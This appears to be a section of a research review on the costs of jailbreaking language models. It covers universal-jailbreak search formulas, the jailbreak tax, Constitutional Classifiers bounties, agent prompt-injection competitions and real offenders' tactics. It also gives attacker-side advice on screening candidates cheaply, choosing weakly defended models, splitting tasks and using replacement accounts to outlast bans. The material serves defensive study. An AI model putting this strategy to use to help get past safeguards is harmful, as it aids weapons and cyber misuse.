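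The attack that uses the most computing requires access to the model's weights. To succeed on half the requests, it needed 20 times as much computing against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as against the 0.5-billion one. The attack that uses the least computing applies ready-made templates. It needed only 2.8 times as much against the larger model, and still succeeded on 94% of requests. An attacker can choose the template attack, so the larger model's resistance to the attack that uses its weights gives it little protection.

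Some of the twentyfold increase also comes from the larger model using more computing per query. The developer of a commercial chatbot runs the model, so an attacker pays the developer's price per query, which may follow computing costs only loosely.

Another comparison, by Ehghaghi and colleagues, of Qwen3-4B with and without extra safety training shows why a developer should look at the attacker's cheapest option. Against an attack in which a second model rewrites the request, the training made the model less robust at small budgets but more robust at large ones. Against the attack that uses the weights, the training raised the success rate within ten queries from 36% to 67%. Templates were the cheapest way to break half the requests on both versions, and the training raised their cost by only 16% (own arithmetic).

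The cost also varied about fivefold with the kind of harm. The safety-trained model was most expensive to break on harassment and bullying and cheapest on cybercrime. A developer that reported only the average would overstate the model's protection against cybercrime, arguably the more serious misuse.

### The dollar cost of finding a reusable jailbreak

The two studies just described mostly measure the cost of getting a model to answer one harmful request at a time. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations of 67 known techniques on each of four leading models.

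The tests found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 per success, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 per success. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Grok, testing a candidate cost about $3.65 on average and 6.3% of candidates worked, which gives about $58 per success (3.65/0.063, own arithmetic).

An experienced tester picked 500 combinations, of which 77% worked on Grok and 46% on Gemini. These rates are 12 and 26 times those for random combinations (own arithmetic). The dollar figures leave out the cost of the tester's experience.

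FAR.AI also models an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and spends carefully. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Survivors go through a full test of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first candidate that passes. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (1/w) × r,

where c is the price of one try, s is the share of candidates that survive the first test, w is the share that pass both tests, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. Suppose c is $0.05, s is 10%, w is 2% and r is 1. The search costs about $44. If the attacker skipped the first test and gave every candidate the full one, it would cost about $258 (own arithmetic).

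The table gives FAR.AI's estimates for this attacker.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

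The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit for cases in which no candidate worked. FAR.AI is 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak by this method would cost at least that much, if one exists. Based on the table, an attacker who wants help with chemistry has an obvious reason to choose Grok, but one who wants help with biology has no reason to prefer any of the four.

The cost also depends on how the attacker divides effort. For Grok, the median cost across the five fields is $925 without a first test, $122 with a first test of 3 requests, $164 with 8 and $323 with 30. An attacker on a limited budget should therefore test many candidates briefly and concentrate on the few that seem promising.

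These estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They exclude attacks that adapt to the target's replies and ignore the cost of lost accounts. In a check against human labels, the automated grading missed 23.6% of real successes, which would make jailbreaks look more expensive than they are. The prices are therefore rough, but the ranking of the models held up when FAR.AI varied its assumptions.

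### Ten variants of one technique

Suppose ten jailbreaks work on each of two models. On the first, all ten are small variations on one technique, while on the second they use ten different techniques. FAR.AI treats the second model as easier to break.

An attacker who draws at random from the same list of candidates is equally likely to hit one of the ten jailbreaks on either model. The chances differ when attackers have different lists. If an attacker has a 50% chance of knowing each technique, independently of the others, they have a 50% chance of being able to break the first model, whose jailbreaks all use one technique, and a 99.9% chance of being able to break the second, whose jailbreaks use ten (own arithmetic). The first model's developer may also be able to stop all ten jailbreaks with one repair.

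FAR.AI measures how similar two jailbreaks are by the share of their techniques that they have in common, ignoring any that every candidate uses. If n equally reliable jailbreaks all overlap by a share ρ, they count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

distinct ones. Ten jailbreaks count as ten if they share nothing, as one if they are identical and as 1.8 if each pair overlaps by half. In the last case, the correction r in the cost formula is 10/1.8, or about 5.5, so the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high as for ten unrelated jailbreaks (own arithmetic).

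### Spreading a fixed cost

A universal jailbreak is expensive to find but cheap to reuse. Suppose an attacker can either break requests one at a time for $4 each, or spend $278 finding a universal jailbreak that works 75% of the time at $0.10 a try, which is about $0.13 per success. The universal jailbreak is cheaper overall from the 72nd success, and after 1,000 successes its average cost, including the $278, is $0.41 per success. This calculation is the report's own and uses invented prices apart from the $278.

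Reuse also changes how much effort is worthwhile. In the race model, suppose an attacker who spends e dollars on a single layer passes it with probability e/(e + 100), and each answer is worth $50. For one answer, even the first dollar brings in only about 50 cents, so the attacker should spend nothing. If the same jailbreak would provide 100 answers, the attacker should spend about $607, for an 86% chance of success (own arithmetic).

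A developer can counter this by detecting and blocking the jailbreak early. In the first example, if the developer blocks it after 20 successes, each success costs about $14, and the attacker would have done better to break requests one at a time. Quick detection can deter an expensive search even if it doesn't stop the first few answers.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking against the classifiers that protect Anthropic's models. A single run produced 135 reusable jailbreaks. Blocking them one by one would barely reduce the value of the run, so a developer would need a fix that stops most of them at once.

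Attackers can also reuse work across models, though less reliably. When Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attacks on a small open model and tried them on a larger one, 15% of requests succeeded. The success rate rose quickly, then levelled off, so more searching on the small model would probably have added little.

### Answers that are worse after a jailbreak

In all these cost figures, a bypass counts as a full success even if the answer is wrong. It is hard to check whether instructions for a weapon would work, or to know how well the model would have answered without its safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained some models to refuse maths or biology questions, and reworded maths problems to sound dangerous so that another model would refuse them.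 They then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the questions answered.

They define the jailbreak tax as

(baseline accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / baseline accuracy,

counting only questions on which the jailbreak got an answer. The baseline is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse.

Successful attacks reduced models' accuracy by anywhere from almost nothing to 92%. Accuracy fell most under attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request, and fell little when attackers retrained the model or showed it many examples of compliance. An attack's success rate did not clearly indicate how much accuracy would fall. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

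The tax can reverse the ranking of two attacks by cost. Suppose each attack costs $2 per question, and the model normally answers 94% of questions correctly. The first attack gets an answer 99% of the time but has a tax of 91%. The second gets an answer half the time and has no tax. The first is cheaper per bypass, at about $2 compared with $4. But it costs about $24 per correct answer, compared with $4.26 for the second (own arithmetic). The user of the first attack also has to work out which few answers are correct.

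### Smaller losses on more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues instead found a large gap between models when they tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%.

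The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Most of the jailbreaks in the newer study disguise the question in some code, and more capable models are better at decoding it. The newer study didn't include attacks in which a second model rewrites the request, which had the highest taxes in the earlier study. Rewriting may lose details that even a very capable model can't recover.

Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each set of questions and reported the best result for each jailbreak. A real attacker has no answer key and may not know which way works best, so their losses could be larger.

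In this study, the losses were larger on questions that need more reasoning. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore goes too far when it cites the study as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable. But Zhu and colleagues are right that a developer shouldn't count on the tax for protection, because the strongest attack they tested avoided most of it.

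### Getting past the classifier with a useful answer

An attacker who cares about quality should compare attacks by multiplying the chance of getting past the safeguards by the share of quality that remains. Zhu and colleagues measured both for the three Claude models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers. The table combines their figures for the classifier alone, which come from only 25 harmful prompts. The last column is our own calculation.

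| Attack | Gets past the classifier | Accuracy lost | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | under 5% | at least 0.87 |
| Best competitor, on two of the models | 84% | 10–14% | 0.72–0.76 |
| Complex codes | 52–92% | about a third | 0.35–0.61 |

Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier. Attackers who depend on complex codes face the trade-off described earlier between disguise and usefulness, but those with the resources to run the automated search mostly avoid this trade-off. Zhu and colleagues found no sign that versions better at fooling the classifier damaged the answers more.

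Even a small loss of quality can matter in a long project. Suppose a project needs 20 correct answers in a row, and the model without safeguards gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of getting all 20 right is 36%. A jailbreak that lowers the accuracy of each answer by a relative 7.7% reduces that chance to 7%. A relative loss of 2%, the figure for Boundary Point Jailbreaking on Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning, reduces it to 24% (own arithmetic). This calculation assumes that the attacker can't spot and correct mistakes, which is more likely to be true for biology than for malicious code.

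## Evidence from competitions, bounties and reported misuse

The attackers in most of those benchmarks were programs that followed a fixed method. Bounties and competitions show what people do when they choose their own methods and earn money if they succeed. Developers' threat reports describe real offenders, but only those a developer has caught.

### A bounty for universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind three layers: refusal training, a classifier on prompts and another on answers. Participants, who knew how the system was built, had to find a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions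 the jailbreak got the model to answer.

Anthropic invited 405 of about 800 applicants to its bounty, and about 183 became active. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the bounty, or about 26 hours each (own arithmetic). The estimate relies partly on participants' own accounts and has a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five, though the best participant reached six by combining reports.

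More than 30 reports answered the easiest question at the half-detail standard, but only four answered the hardest.

The most successful participants mostly exploited the grading. They asked vaguer, more innocent questions and collected long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target the weakest component, here the evaluation. The prizes rewarded this approach, but a criminal gains nothing from an answer that merely scores well. The bounty results probably overstate how much useful help people obtained, and may also understate what they could have found under stricter grading.

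One report that initially seemed to contain a universal jailbreak had benefited from a software fault that let users see up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. None of the formulas for layered defence accounts for faults in the software that connects the layers.

Sharma and colleagues also reran a sample of the bounty prompts with different layers in place. The attack success rate was about 16% with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Refusal training therefore stopped about an eighth of the successful attacks, the input classifier 86% of the rest, and the output classifier 75% of what remained (own arithmetic). These shares suggest that the classifiers deserved most of the defender's effort. However, participants had written the prompts to beat all the layers together,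 so the shares might differ for other attacks. The classifiers in the bounty would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product.

### A week open to the public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a model protected by classifiers of this kind. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got the model to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case of one.

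Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, which is consistent with the previous result. If finding one takes 3,700 hours on average, and every hour is equally productive, there is still a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours (own arithmetic).

Only about 1% of participants answered all eight questions, and the true share may be lower. Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which is also the reported total number of participants, so the total seems to leave out anyone who gave up before passing it.

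Two days into the test, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass every level and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. All the complete successes came after this announcement, but also after several days of practice, so the timing doesn't show how much the money mattered. Participants also had an automatic grader, which a criminal would lack, to check whether an answer was detailed enough.

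### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four versions of the defence. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Defence | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
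|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one for flagged cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second version replaced the first version's two layers with a single classifier, and the rate of vulnerabilities fell by about half. Attackers had learned to produce exchanges that were recognisably harmful only when the prompt and the answer were read together. The single classifier reads both, though it uses about 50% more computing than the original pair. A developer may therefore do better with one layer that reads the whole exchange than with two that each read part of it.

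The vulnerability counts are small. If the newest version were no better than the oldest, its test would still find at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time (own arithmetic). The three newer versions together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest version's rate, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

Before testing the last two versions, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions, and replaced four of the eight questions. An attack that answered six questions still counted as a high-risk vulnerability, but participants now had less reason to look for one or report it, which may explain part of the fall in the count.

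The newest version combines two different kinds of safeguard, a probe and a separate classifier. On saved attacks, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the mixed pair stopped more attacks. This agrees with Yang's finding that adding a rule layer to a judge helps more than adding a second judge. The newest version also uses 3.5% as much computing as the oldest, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial. Better design can thus increase protection without a larger budget, which models with fixed effectiveness ratios do not account for.

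### How long an attacker should expect to search

The only successful attack on the newest version took 30 hours, but participants spent about 1,736 hours in total, so 30 hours is a poor figure to plan on. At an average of one success per 1,736 hours, someone with 30 hours has a 1.7% chance of finding such a vulnerability (own arithmetic). The chance is surely higher for a skilled attacker and lower for a beginner.

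Bounties can also miss the most capable attackers, which can make a defence look stronger than it is. No participant found a universal jailbreak that made the third version answer in about as much detail as an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every system they tried. In tests concerning biological misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model, but a model released six months later took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer.

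### Attacking another system instead

An attacker can choose a less protected model than the one that takes 7 hours to jailbreak. The institute found that protection varied widely even among very recent models, and that jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests outside biology. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably better protected.

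Whether an attacker spends the time to break the strong defence depends on how much better the protected model's help is. Suppose an attacker values an hour of work at 1 unit, help from the weakly defended model at 4 and help from the strongly defended one at 10. After subtracting the time needed to break each defence, the attacker gains about 3.8 from the weakly defended model and 3 from the other, and so chooses the weakly defended one. If the better help were worth 12, the attacker would gain 5 from it and would spend the 7 hours needed to break the strong defence (own arithmetic, with invented values).

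Attackers can also run a model with openly available weights. They can then leave out the separate classifiers, and the institute notes that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals. Because these attackers control the whole system, they do not need to divide their effort among layers.

Strong safeguards on the most capable models can still delay misuse until weaker or open models catch up. The institute calls this delay an adaptation buffer and suggests using that time to strengthen other defences. The benefit shrinks as the capability gap closes, even if no one breaks the safeguards.

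### Competitions to hijack agents

Gray Swan's agent competition in March and April 2025 let participants choose among many targets. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of behaviour the competition targeted.

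Instructions hidden in outside data worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same company often shared weaknesses. An attacker who wants to reach many systems might therefore benefit from attacking a more robust model first and reusing what works on the others.

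Gray Swan awarded prizes from a $171,800 pool for the total number of successes, for speed and for being first. Participants competing for the most successes had good reason to look for easy targets. The organisers added OpenAI's o3 model late in the competition, when participants already had practice and working attacks. According to the paper, this may have inflated o3's measured attack success rate.

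In a later round, participants had to make an agent take a harmful action and hide it from its user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes by 464 participants against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or from about one success in 200 attempts to about one in 12 (own arithmetic).

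Success was also very uneven across participants. Dziemian and colleagues say a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, so the average of 19 successes per person (own arithmetic) describes few participants. Everyone could switch freely between scenarios and between models, whose names were hidden. Most models still attracted between 130 and 160 people, so the differences in success rates between models don't seem to come simply from how many people attacked each one.

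The number of successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The success rate didn't fall, possibly because participants could move to new targets and the organisers released scenarios in waves. Repeated attempts at the same tasks would normally succeed less and less often.

### What counts as an attempt

A competition's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. In the later round, participants made 271,588 attempts but submitted only 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the attempts and 12.8% of the submissions (own arithmetic). Participants chose what to submit after seeing how the agent responded, so the higher figure mainly reflects how well they recognised promising attempts. They may also have left some successful attempts unsubmitted.

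Participants saw the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. An attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better.

Prizes can change what a successful attack looks like. In the human competition run by Nasr and colleagues, the shortest successful prompt for each challenge earned $200, and another participant could take the prize by finding a shorter one. People therefore had a reason to keep working on challenges they had already beaten. A defender who used these prompts as a sample of real attacks would probably expect real attacks to be shorter than they are.

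The later round has become a recurring event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in April, June, July and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty on production agents, in which people attack the model together with the software that companies build around it. The bounty should provide more evidence about complete stacks than simulated tasks do.

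None of these events measured how attackers divide effort between layers. No published experiment seems to have given attackers a fixed budget, let them choose which layer to work on and recorded their choices. The competitions show how people choose models and scenarios, but the best responses calculated for stacks of layers have not been tested on people.

### What real offenders do

Developers' threat reports describe attackers who are often less methodical than modelled attackers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group found in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that attackers mostly tried published jailbreak prompts or basic rewording against Gemini's safeguards, without success. They didn't develop attacks tailored to the system. They behaved more like an attacker with a small budget and little feedback than one who carefully balances effort across layers.

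Other attackers avoid the layers by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a group that gave Claude small tasks without revealing their purpose and claimed to be doing defensive security work. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. OpenAI's October 2025 update on *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who asked for components after the model had refused openly malicious requests. OpenAI's threat model includes this case, in which every step is permissible.

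OpenAI's report also describes operators who used its models alongside other companies' models. Google's threat researchers reported in November 2025 that a Russian state group had used malware that sent requests to an open-weight model. These cases support counting other models among an attacker's options. They don't show how often attackers switch models, or whether they switch because a model refused a request.

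Threat reports cover only detected cases, and the chance of detection depends on the attacker's strategy. In a hypothetical example with invented figures, 100 offenders keep trying after a refusal and another 100 move to an open model. If the developer detects half of those who stay and 5% of those who leave, its records contain 50 offenders who stayed and 5 who left. Someone reading those records might conclude that most offenders persist, when only half do.

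### Bans and replacement accounts

Detection changes the value of trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability h. The attacker gets another attempt only after a failure without a ban, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − h). Adding up the chances of success on every possible attempt gives

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − h)) = p / (p + h − ph).

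If p is 1% and h is 5%, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability 17%. Without bans, an attacker with unlimited attempts would be certain to succeed. The table gives other values (own calculations).

| Chance of success per attempt | 1% ban risk per failure | 5% ban risk | 20% ban risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 9.1% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Bans favour attackers who practise elsewhere first. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a ban. If practice on an imitation of the system raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1% to 5%, the chance of success before a ban rises from 17% to 51% (own arithmetic).

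Cheap replacement accounts weaken this protection. With p at 1% and h at 5%, an attacker with three accounts succeeds 42% of the time, and one with ten succeeds 84% of the time. An attacker who keeps buying accounts until one succeeds needs about six on average, which costs about $60 at $10 each, or about $3,000 if identity checks raise the price to $500 (own arithmetic, with invented prices).

Bans are far more effective when the defender hides which layer blocked an attempt. In the earlier example of three layers that each pass one attempt in 100, layer-by-layer search took about 300 tries. If each failure carries a 5% risk of a ban, an attacker has only a 0.5% chance of finishing that search on one account. But an attacker who uses what they have learned to resume on a new account after each ban needs only about 16 accounts on average, compared with about 50,000 for blind search (own arithmetic).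 Recognising that a new account belongs to the same person also makes bans far more effective.

These calculations treat every failure alike. A developer that watches an account more closely after each suspicious request would raise h over time, so a long search would be riskier than the formula implies. A patient attacker could mix in harmless requests to look less suspicious.

Harmless users can also lose their accounts. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of their requests, and each flag has a 5% chance of leading to a ban, someone who makes 1,000 requests has about a 2.5% chance of being banned (own arithmetic). A large company would anger many customers this way, which is a good reason to have a person review an account before banning it.

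### Patching during and after the search

In Anthropic's public test, the classifiers stayed the same all week. The company says that in real use it could investigate people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update the defence when it finds a weakness. Attackers may then have little time to use a working jailbreak, or may have to start again if they haven't found one.

Frequent patching disrupts long searches more than short ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one universal jailbreak against their second version took 100 hours to find, compared with 30 hours for the vulnerability in the newest version. Suppose an attacker works five hours a day, and each day there is a 10% chance of an update that wipes out their progress. A 30-hour search then has a 53% chance of finishing before such an update, and a 100-hour search has a 12% chance (own arithmetic). An attacker facing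 frequent updates should therefore prefer a quick attempt at a minor goal to a long search for a universal jailbreak, unless what they learn remains useful after the updates.

For open-weight models, the developer can publish an improved version but cannot change the copies that people have already downloaded.
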